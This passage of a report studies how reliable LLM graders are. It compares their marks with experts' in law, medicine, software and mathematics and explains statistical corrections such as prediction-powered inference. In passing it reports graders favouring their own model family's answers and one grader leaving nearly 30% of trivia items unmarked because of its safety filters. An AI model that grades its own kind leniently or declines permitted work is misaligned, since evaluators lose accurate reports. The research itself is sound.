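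### Repeated verdicts

Evaluators often test a grader by running it twice. When Han and colleagues had Opus grade 300 answers again without a reference, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, but its verdicts were right only 84.9% of the time. It therefore repeated most of its errors, and taking the majority verdict from several runs would not have corrected them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

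These graders are reliable without being valid, but their inconsistency is still worth measuring because it proves that some verdicts are wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. When all the answers came from one model and were similar in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Having the grader write its own rubric first reduced these inconsistencies by 16%. People who made the same comparisons were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

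Across the 13 models, those with fewer contradictions also tended to do better on benchmarks with human labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Consistency is therefore a reasonable way to choose a grader when no labels exist, although these comparisons mostly concern which answer is better, which is a vaguer question than which is correct.

### Questions with no known answer

For some questions, no reference answer can exist yet. *UQ* is a set of 500 such questions, which Nie and colleagues selected from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The selected questions had been online for at least two years and had attracted many readers. Most are in mathematics and science, but some ask, for example, for the title of a half-remembered novel.

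The team designed its graders to rule out wrong answers and leave the rest to people. The main version checks each answer in three stages. The first guesses the question from the answer and compares that guess with the real question, the second checks facts and logic, and the third judges whether the answer is correct. Each stage runs its check three times, and the answer is rejected if it fails any of them.

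Because nobody could score these graders on unsolved questions, the team first tried them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The published percentages imply that 65 of the answers were right. When simply asked to judge correctness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 445 answers, of which 59 were right. That is 13%, the same share as among all 500, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The strictest combination required both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass an answer at every stage. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right.

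The grader's verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. The grader was still far more useful than that, because an expert who read only the 40 answers it accepted would find a right one in every two or three. However, the expert would miss the 49 right answers it rejected.

The three-stage grader passed answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. People were able to check 91 of these answers and found 10 right, or 11%. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 31% of the answers the same grader passed were right. This share would fall somewhat even if the grader's error rates stayed the same, because when fewer of the answers being graded are right, a larger share of those that pass are wrong. Many of the wrong answers cited sources that don't exist, which someone with a search engine can discover without solving the question.

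The graders couldn't rank the models either. Four of the five answering models came first under at least one of the six graders. These models are now old, and newer ones answer and grade much better. But an unsolved question still has no answer key to check a grader against, so the grader's error rate has to be measured on other questions or by having experts check its verdicts.

### What to report about a grader

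*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing an LLM judge. Its 45 questions, on five cards, cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evidence that the grader works. The form grew out of work on summarization, safety and data labelling, so some questions are less relevant to marking answers right or wrong. Filling in the whole form would also take a while for a small evaluation.

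Anyone who wants to repeat the work on the statistics questions will need the set-up card most, which records the exact model and version, the date of use, the sampling settings, the full prompt and the rule that turns verdicts into a score. The date is needed because companies update or withdraw their models without notice. If the grader had reference answers, the evaluator should also record who wrote them, who verified them and how many turned out to be wrong.

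The trial card records whether the evaluator tested the grader on difficult cases as well as a random sample, and which prompts and models the evaluator tried and dropped. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the final grader was the first attempt or the one out of twenty that happened to agree best with the experts. *LLJ Cards* also calls for an explanation of why the evaluator stopped adjusting the grader.

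Evidence that a grader is valid should include more than percentage agreement. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader checked whether 105 responses described a problem faithfully, and it agreed with the researchers on 102. But it had passed all 105, including the three unfaithful ones, so its kappa was 0. Reporting sensitivity (102 of 102 faithful responses passed) separately from specificity (0 of 3 unfaithful responses rejected) makes this failure obvious. The counts should be reported too, because three unfaithful responses are too few to measure specificity precisely.

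The researchers replaced one of the answering models partway through that study and checked the grader again on 21 of the new model's responses. This is good practice because a grader's error rates depend on whose answers it marks. Han and colleagues' grader accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text, but 47% of those from a system that queried a database. Researchers should report error rates for each model, because an average over all systems would hide this difference.

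A report should include the answers the grader left without a verdict, just as it should include the experts' "not sure" marks. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview left nearly 30% of the trivia questions unmarked because of its safety filters, while the other two graders skipped only a few.

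## Comparing automated grades with experts' grades in four fields

An evaluator can test an automated grader by having experts mark some of the same answers. Researchers have done this in professional work, medicine, law and mathematics, with results ranging from near-perfect agreement to marks more than 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The results vary partly because the tasks differ. They also depend on how the grades are compared, since the same grader can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

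### Single answers and system averages

The most direct comparison is item-level agreement, which is how often the grader and an expert give an answer the same mark. Many papers instead report system-level agreement, which is the correlation between the grader's average mark for each AI system and the experts' average mark for it. The correlation is 1 if plotting one set of averages against the other gives a rising straight line.

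In an invented example, four systems each answer 100 questions. An automated grader rejects 20% of each system's right answers and passes 30% of its wrong ones.

| System | Right, according to experts | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers passed | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 3 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 9 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| D | 30 | 6 | 21 | 45 |

The grader ranks the systems in the correct order, with a correlation of exactly 1, but 96 of its 400 marks are wrong. It also puts the best and worst systems 30 points apart, when the real gap is 60.

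The perfect correlation is no accident of these numbers. If a grader has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ for every system, a system with accuracy $\theta$ will score

$$s\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta) = (1-t) + (s+t-1)\theta$$

This is a straight line in $\theta$. Any grader that passes right answers more often than wrong ones will therefore reach a correlation of 1, given enough questions, if its error rates are the same for every system. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between systems. If the grader passed 60% of system C's wrong answers instead of 30%, C would score 70 and overtake B.

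A high correlation is good evidence that a grader can rank systems like the ones in the test. It doesn't show whether the grader's mark on a particular answer is right, or whether a score is too high or too low. For that, the evaluator needs to know how often the grader agrees with experts on individual answers, and how its errors divide between false passes, which raise a score, and false rejections, which lower it.

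Experts also disagree with each other, so no grader can match all of them. A grader's agreement with experts is usually compared with how often two experts agree. For that comparison to be fair, the grader must also be compared with individual experts. The majority view of ten physicians is probably more accurate than any one physician's view, so a competent grader will agree with the majority more often than with an individual. Comparing that higher figure with the agreement between two individual physicians would make the grader look better than it is.

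### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, with a human professional's for the same task. The experts were not told which was which, but some could probably guess, since Grok's deliverables occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the OpenAI team also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

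A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict $H$ and the automated grader's verdict $A$, the agreement is

$$1 - |H - A|$$

so a tie counts as half an agreement with either of the other verdicts. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% between two experts.

The five-point gap looks small partly because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Above that baseline, the automated grader achieved about three-quarters as much agreement as the experts did.

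The gap could mean that the grader makes roughly 26 mistakes in 100 comparisons where an expert makes 18. This estimate assumes that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that everyone errs independently. Under those assumptions, two experts who are each right 82% of the time agree on about 71% of pairs, and a grader that agrees with such experts on 66% of pairs is right about 74% of the time.

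Under the same assumptions, the majority of three experts would be right more than 90% of the time, but three runs of one grader would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

The grader's agreement with experts also varied by model. It was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own responses. Experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, because these models' work is harder to tell from a professional's, so bias doesn't explain the whole drop. For other companies' models, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other. Using the grader to compare an OpenAI model with a rival therefore means comparing scores with different errors.

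The grader couldn't reliably mark 12 of the 220 public tasks, for instance because they required internet access, so the agreement figures leave them out. The team still recommends human experts as the main method. The experts also weighed structure, style and appearance, so their verdicts are only partly about correctness.

### Software tests and maintainers' review

In software, the automated grader is often a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and a model's patch (a proposed change to the code) passes if the tests succeed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed 296 patches by five models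 from 2024 and 2025 without knowing where each patch came from. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

The share of patches that maintainers would accept was 35 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, averaged over the five models. But METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment the gap was 24 points, and maintainers would still reject roughly half of the patches that passed.

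The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, so it is less certain than the published margin of error suggests. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. The published counts imply that on average 56% of the patches passed the tests and 21% satisfied the maintainers, so the adjusted gap could be from about 18 to 30 points.

The maintainers sorted their reasons for rejecting patches into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. A patch with bad style may work perfectly, so some of the gap arises because maintainers judge more than the tests do. The other two reasons are errors, and both occurred in patches that had passed the tests.

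Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, and these tests can reject other solutions that work. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified, whose makers screened the tests for it. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found valid patches for only one of the problems.

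The experiment was harder for the models than normal work would be, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The models are also old now, and METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

### Medicine

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in the missing words on 3,800 German flashcards for medical students. Using the card's own answer as a guide, physicians marked each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Ten physicians marked the same 200 questions, and at least two marked each of the others. Nine models then graded all the answers by the same criteria.

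On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61. To compare the models fairly, Philipp and colleagues also checked each physician against the majority of the other nine.

| Compared with a majority of physicians | Same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One physician, on average | 88.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 |
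| Gemma 3 4B (the weakest grader) | 69.2% | 0.33 |

Gemini 3 Flash came close to the physicians. Its kappa was 0.69 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.75), so it could be somewhat worse than a typical physician or slightly better. The kappa between pairs of physicians was lower, at 0.61, but that difference does not show that Gemini beat them. Adding four other graders and taking a majority vote made almost no difference.

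The models differed from the physicians much more in how often they abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, and five of the other seven graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. Gemini's kappa is more impressive because the kappas leave out abstentions, so the physicians could skip answers they were unsure about while Gemini marked every one. But an evaluator who relies on Gemini alone gets no sign of which answers need a specialist.

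Five of the nine graders had also answered the questions. Four of them passed their own answers more often than graders from other model families passed the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4 points stricter. This comparison can't separate a preference for one's own answers from general leniency, because a grader that passes more of everyone's answers also passes more of its own. Either way, differences this large can change which model ranks higher. The physicians judged Gemini 2.5 Flash right on 66% of questions and GPT-5 Nano right on 57%, so a 10-point bias towards GPT-5 Nano would reverse their order.

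### Law

Automated marks were much further from experts' marks when the answer was an entire legal judgment. Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and people who want to join it must write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take this exam under the candidates' time limit. The official examiners marked the three judgments, and the researchers then had GPT-4o mark them too, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

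| Model | Substance (of 90): examiners | Substance: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): examiners | Language: GPT-4o | Total: examiners | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed according to the examiners but passed easily according to GPT-4o. The two sets of marks were fairly close on language, at least for the two larger models, and nearly all the difference was in the marks for substance. The examiners gave every model 0 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave every model 28.

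GPT-4o made these errors even though its prompt included the correct analysis. A reference answer is most useful when the grader only has to match a result, but here GPT-4o had to judge whether several pages of reasoning applied the right law to the facts. The texts were also persuasive. Even the examiners at first thought they looked like sound judgments, and found the faults on closer reading.

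The correlation between the two columns of totals is 0.80, although GPT-4o's totals are 63 points too high on average. A correlation from three texts means very little, but the example shows that correlation ignores the level of the marks. This matters for benchmarks such as *PLawBench* (2026), which covers legal practice and chose its grader by correlation with the scores of three legal experts. That is a reasonable way to choose a grader for ranking models, but it wouldn't reveal that a grader is too generous to all of them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law, compares its grader with repeated runs, five other models and several human graders, but only the comparison with human graders can reveal leniency that all the models share.

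The Polish result is striking, but it rests on one case, three texts and a grader that was already old. The examiners probably knew they were marking AI-written work and may have graded it harshly. But some of the faults are indisputable, such as citations of articles that don't exist.

In a larger legal study, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write three documents for each of 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, an attorney either chose the better document in each pair or scored each document with a detailed rubric. Fifty-one attorneys took part.

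In the paired comparisons, attorneys preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements of all the attorneys on each task (about 17) to rank the three quality levels, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91. Averaging can therefore make human verdicts look much better too. The rubrics did worse, with 54.2% for single judgements and a correlation of 0.15 after pooling, and took more than twice as long.

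An attorney's preference matched the majority of the others on the same comparison only 66.2% of the time, although the attorneys usually saw different versions of the documents. GPT-5.4 then did the same work. Its ordering of the three levels had an average rank correlation with the attorneys' of 0.38 for comparisons and 0.20 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better, with 0.61 and 0.24, but the difference could be chance because three levels can be ordered in only six ways. Even random orderings would typically give an average correlation about 0.13 above or below zero over 30 tasks.

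The attorneys' choices may also be a weaker measure of legal quality than they seem. Documents intended to be better tended to be longer, and when the team regenerated the weaker document to make it the longer one, the preference for the better document shrank. Under the team's assumptions, about two-thirds of the attorneys' advantage over chance was associated with length. An attorney and a model could therefore agree because both favour longer documents, although a longer document may also be better because it covers more.

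### Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found both near-perfect and mediocre agreement between automated graders and human experts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, they built two graders on Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested them on olympiad-level problems. One compares a short final answer with the reference, allowing for different notation, and it agreed with the experts on 791 of 800 answers. The other scores a whole proof out of 7, using a reference solution and marking guidelines.

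The proof grader's average scores for 14 public models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on an easier set of 30 problems and 0.93 on a harder one. Averaging over 30 problems makes random errors about five times smaller than on a single proof. The models' scores also ranged from 12% to 89% on the easier set, so even a rough grader could have ranked most of them correctly. The correlation was 0.87 for 170 of the team's internal systems, which were presumably more alike.

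The grader sometimes missed a serious logical error or penalized a correct proof for taking an unusual route, so Luong and colleagues advise using it alongside human checks when the mark on an individual proof matters. In a separate test, models had to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same category as the experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

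*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used the same 1,000 proofs but made the task easier. The graders received a reference solution, and the result was either pass or fail, with 6 points or more counting as a pass. Three inexpensive open-weight models each graded every proof. Their grades can be combined by requiring all three to pass a proof or by taking a majority vote.

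| Rule | Same result as experts | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 45 | 76 | 31.0% |
| Majority vote | 86.3% | 107 | 30 | 41.8% |
| Experts | – | – | – | 34.1% |

The two rules agree with the experts almost equally often, so percentage agreement alone would give an evaluator little reason to choose between them, but their overall scores differ by 11 points. The unanimous rule is better for someone who wants to trust the proofs that pass, though the experts failed about one in seven of those.

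Many of these errors are disagreements about partial credit. Of the 45 proofs that the unanimous rule wrongly passed, 32 had received 4 or 5 points from the experts. The graders' instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a grader that found such a proof mostly right had to round it up to a pass. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. Its marks agreed with the experts' on 22 and the graders' on 18. This suggests many of the cases were close, but another model's marks can't establish who was right.

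On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, or more often, at a hundredth of the price. But when Grayzel repeated the test on 435 proofs from another collection, the best and worst of the three cheap graders, ranked by kappa, switched places.

University mathematics shows how much a grader's errors can depend on the subject. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems from ten areas. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Where possible, two experts worked on each problem, and a third settled disputes. Seven models then graded the proofs. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs.

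The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest of the seven models, passing 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. It was therefore wrong on about 21% of all the proofs, but the two kinds of error mostly offset each other in its overall pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest rate of false passes, at 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

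Most of the graders were too lenient overall, but not in every subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without a written derivation, while the models mark proofs down for omitting it. In combinatorics, a proof can look rigorous and still contain an error that a model overlooks. If so, a benchmark's average score could rise just because its makers replaced some complex analysis problems with combinatorics problems.

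### Features that go with close agreement

The results fall into a rough order when each is compared with the agreement a grader could reach without reading the answers, for example by always giving the most common mark.

| What the grader decided | Agreement with experts | Without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a short mathematical answer matches the reference (Luong and colleagues) | 98.9% | 66% |
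| Whether an olympiad proof passes, given a reference solution (Grayzel) | 87.9% | 66% |
| Whether a short clinical answer is correct (Philipp and colleagues) | 87.8% | about 60% |
| Whether a university-level proof passes (Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro) | about 82% | 68% |
| Which of two pieces of professional work is better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 65.7% | at least 50% |
| Which of four categories a proof belongs to, without a reference (Luong and colleagues) | 54% | about 25% |

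Automated grades agree most closely with experts' grades when the answer is short and the grader can compare it with a reference, and less closely when the grader has to find a flaw in a long argument or weigh several qualities at once. The table isn't enough to establish that these features cause the difference, because its rows also differ in their graders, experts and mix of good and bad answers.

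Contrasts within one study are better evidence. Both of Luong's graders used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap between short answers and proofs isn't due to a change of model. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's grades for the same texts were close to the examiners' on language and far from them on substance. One simple explanation is that a model can recognize legal vocabulary or the form of a proof from the text alone, but checking whether a cited provision applies or a step follows requires the knowledge being tested.

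Agreement also depends on the quality of the answers. In GDPval, the automated grader and the experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Agreement measured on older models may therefore overstate how well a grader will do on better ones.

More elaborate instructions do not seem to reliably improve automated grading. In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of instructing a grader on four sets of material that experts had scored: persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks, and attempts to make models produce harmful output. Putting the whole rubric into one prompt worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria, or having software rewrite the prompt, usually did worse. Gonzalez and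 colleagues likewise found that a more specific rubric barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts.

The RAND team's best automated grader sometimes matched or beat a few non-expert human graders. This supports replacing non-experts with a model, but it doesn't show that the model could replace the experts who supplied the scores. The team advises checking a grader against experts in the field before using it.

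It is still unclear whether graders favour their own model family. The GDPval and clinical results suggest that they do, but Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect after adjusting for each grader's general strictness and the quality of the proofs. The clinical study held quality constant by comparing marks on the same answers, but its main comparison did not adjust for graders' strictness, which may explain the difference. The effect may also depend on the task, since the proofs had problem-specific rubrics, while grading the GDPval deliverables left room for taste.

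There is too little evidence on law to tell whether the grader made mistakes because legal reasoning is difficult or because it was an older model. A current model might notice a non-existent article that GPT-4o missed, but nobody has repeated the Polish comparison with a newer grader. In software, the gap METR found is based on three projects and on models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

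For the hundred statistics questions, the letter answers are easy to mark once there is a key, but the written justifications are harder to grade reliably. They are closer to the university proofs, where even the grader with the fewest false passes accepted more than a third of the faulty proofs. That grader's error rate on statistics justifications could be much lower or higher, and could differ between a question on p-values and one on survival analysis. The evaluator therefore has to measure the rate on these answers rather than use one from another field.

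## Correcting automated grades with a small expert sample

An evaluator can measure a grader's errors on the answers at hand and use them to correct its total. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw answers at random from the set under evaluation. These form the *calibration sample*.
2. Have experts mark the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and have the automated grader mark it too.
3. Subtract the share of the sample that the experts passed from the share that the grader passed. The result estimates how many points too high the grader's scores are.
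4. Have the grader mark all the other answers, and subtract the same number of points from the share it passes.

This corrects only the total. The evaluator still doesn't know which of the grader's other marks are wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an automated grader passes 800 of 1,000 answers from one model. Experts and the grader both mark another 100 answers, drawn at random from the same source.

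| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 65 | 15 |
| Grader fails | 3 | 17 |

The grader passes 80 of these answers and the experts pass 68, so the grader's scores are about 12 points too high. The corrected accuracy is 80 − 12 = 68%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%.

Without the correction, the evaluator would report 80% with an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. That interval excludes 68% because it covers only sampling error. The experts' 100 marks alone would give 68% with an interval of about 59% to 77%. Adding the 1,000 automated marks narrows this interval only slightly, about as much as 20 more expert marks would.

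### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction for scientific measurements in general. Let $f$ be the grader's mark and $y$ the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With $N$ automated marks and $n$ answers in the calibration sample, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

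The first term is the grader's score, and the second is its average error on the calibration sample. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, the formula requires no assumption about how the grader errs. If the grader scores answers too high, the excess is the same on average in both terms and cancels. But this holds only if the calibration sample is random, comes from the same source as the other answers, and was not used to build the grader.

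The variance also has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

In the example, $f - y$ is 1 for 15 answers, −1 for 3 and 0 for the other 82. Its average is 0.12 and its variance is $0.18 - 0.12^2 = 0.1656$. The grader's marks have a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The variance of the corrected estimate is therefore $0.1656/100 + 0.16/1000 = 0.0018$, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points and a margin of ±8.4. The first term is about ten times the second, so even a million automated marks would only reduce the margin to ±8.0.

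A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the experts' marks alone. If the grader disagreed with the experts on 30% of answers, equally often in each direction, the variance of $f - y$ would be 0.30, while the variance of the experts' marks is only 0.22. A later version, called PPI++, therefore gives the automated marks a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

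Here $\bar{y}$ is the experts' pass rate, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the grader's pass rates on the large set and on the calibration sample. A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6. The estimate stays at 68%, but the automated marks now help as much as about 40 extra expert marks would, instead of 20.

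For pass/fail marks, this tuned correction can be read as replacing each automated mark with the experts' pass rate for answers that got that mark. The experts passed 65 of the 80 answers that the grader passed (81%) and 3 of the 20 that it failed (15%), so each automated pass counts as 0.81 of a right answer and each automated fail as 0.15. This gives $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.68$. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this calculation is equivalent to the tuned correction in large samples, and that no standard method using only these marks is more precise.

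### The correction from sensitivity and specificity

An older method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a grader has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, it passes a share $w = s\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta)$ of the answers. Solving for the accuracy $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{w + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In the example, the grader passed 65 of the 68 right answers, so $s = 0.956$, and rejected 17 of the 32 wrong ones, so $t = 0.531$. The result is $0.331/0.487 = 0.68$, the same as before. But the 95% interval is now about 54% to 82%, wider than the interval from the experts' marks alone.

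The method loses precision for two reasons. Dividing by 0.487 roughly doubles every sampling error in the numerator. The method also does not use the experts' pass rate of 68 in 100, and uses their marks only to estimate the two error rates.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than even the untuned prediction-powered estimate, unless the grader is perfect. They also simulated sets of 2,000 answers with about 20, 100 or 200 expert marks. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

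A test on real data used people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. A random tenth of the votes served as the calibration sample, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned correction and 35 to 44 with the untuned one. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, almost the whole range. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

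The tuned correction was clearly the best of the three, but it may not have been worth using here. A tenth of the data is only 41 to 49 votes, and those votes alone would give a 90% interval at most about 26 points wide. The graders were weak, with $s + t$ between 1.14 and 1.46 (guessing gives 1), so they seem to have added little or nothing.

The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the share of right answers in the calibration sample need not match the share in the set under evaluation. An evaluator whose model is rarely wrong could add wrong answers from elsewhere to measure specificity. This works only if the grader errs as often on the added answers as on the model's own wrong answers.

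### A grader calibrated on one model and used on another

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ between models, so correcting every model's score with rates measured on one model can rank them wrongly. Suppose the grader passes 90% of right answers from both model A and model B, but rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and 90% of B's, because B's mistakes are easier to spot. A is right on 60% of questions and B on 65%. The grader then passes 66% of A's answers and 62% of B's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives the right result for A, 60%, but only 53% for B. The evaluator would report that B is 7 points worse when it is 5 points better. This error is larger than the one in the raw scores, which put B only 4 points behind.

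Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can happen with real models. The study compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large graded the answers.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
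| Raw grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind when it was almost 5 points ahead, and the interval was far from the true difference. Separate calibrations avoided the false result, but the Rogan–Gladen interval was then too wide to be useful.

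The tuned correction correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by 10 points, possibly because the calibration sample happened to be unrepresentative. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones, so the tuned correction relied almost entirely on that sample. The overestimate was similar with a second grader, Gemma 4 31B.

Fiedler recommends checking two things before trusting a corrected comparison: Youden's index for each model and the difference between the two values. The index, $J = s + t - 1$, is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, which was a clear warning against using one calibration for both models. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval included zero, but the shared calibration still produced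 a false lead for Qwen. A large difference in $J$ is therefore a good reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. Measuring the difference also requires expert marks on both models' answers, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

The same problem can arise between topics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes 860 student essays on four subjects, which six models graded on a five-point scale. The average of their grades agreed well with trained raters on a sample of 30 essays per subject (weighted kappa of 0.66). The automated grades differed significantly between subjects (p = 0.0002), but the raters' grades for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one subject and underrated those on another.

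Correcting the automated grades with the 30 essays per subject removed the false finding. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, the corrected test found a difference in only 5% of them, about the rate expected from chance. High agreement alone doesn't prevent false findings. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail marks, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false differences about 37% of the time.

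### How many expert marks a grader can save

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the grader's marks and the experts' marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that, however many automated marks there are, each expert mark is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

expert marks without a grader. In the worked example, $\rho$ is 0.57 and the limit is 1.48. The 100 expert marks can therefore never be worth more than 148.

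Their main result concerns graders that are no more accurate than the model they mark. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the limit is at most 2, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many expert marks as without the grader. The result holds under these conditions:

- Experts and the grader both give pass/fail marks.
- The grader agrees with the experts on at least 50% of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right.
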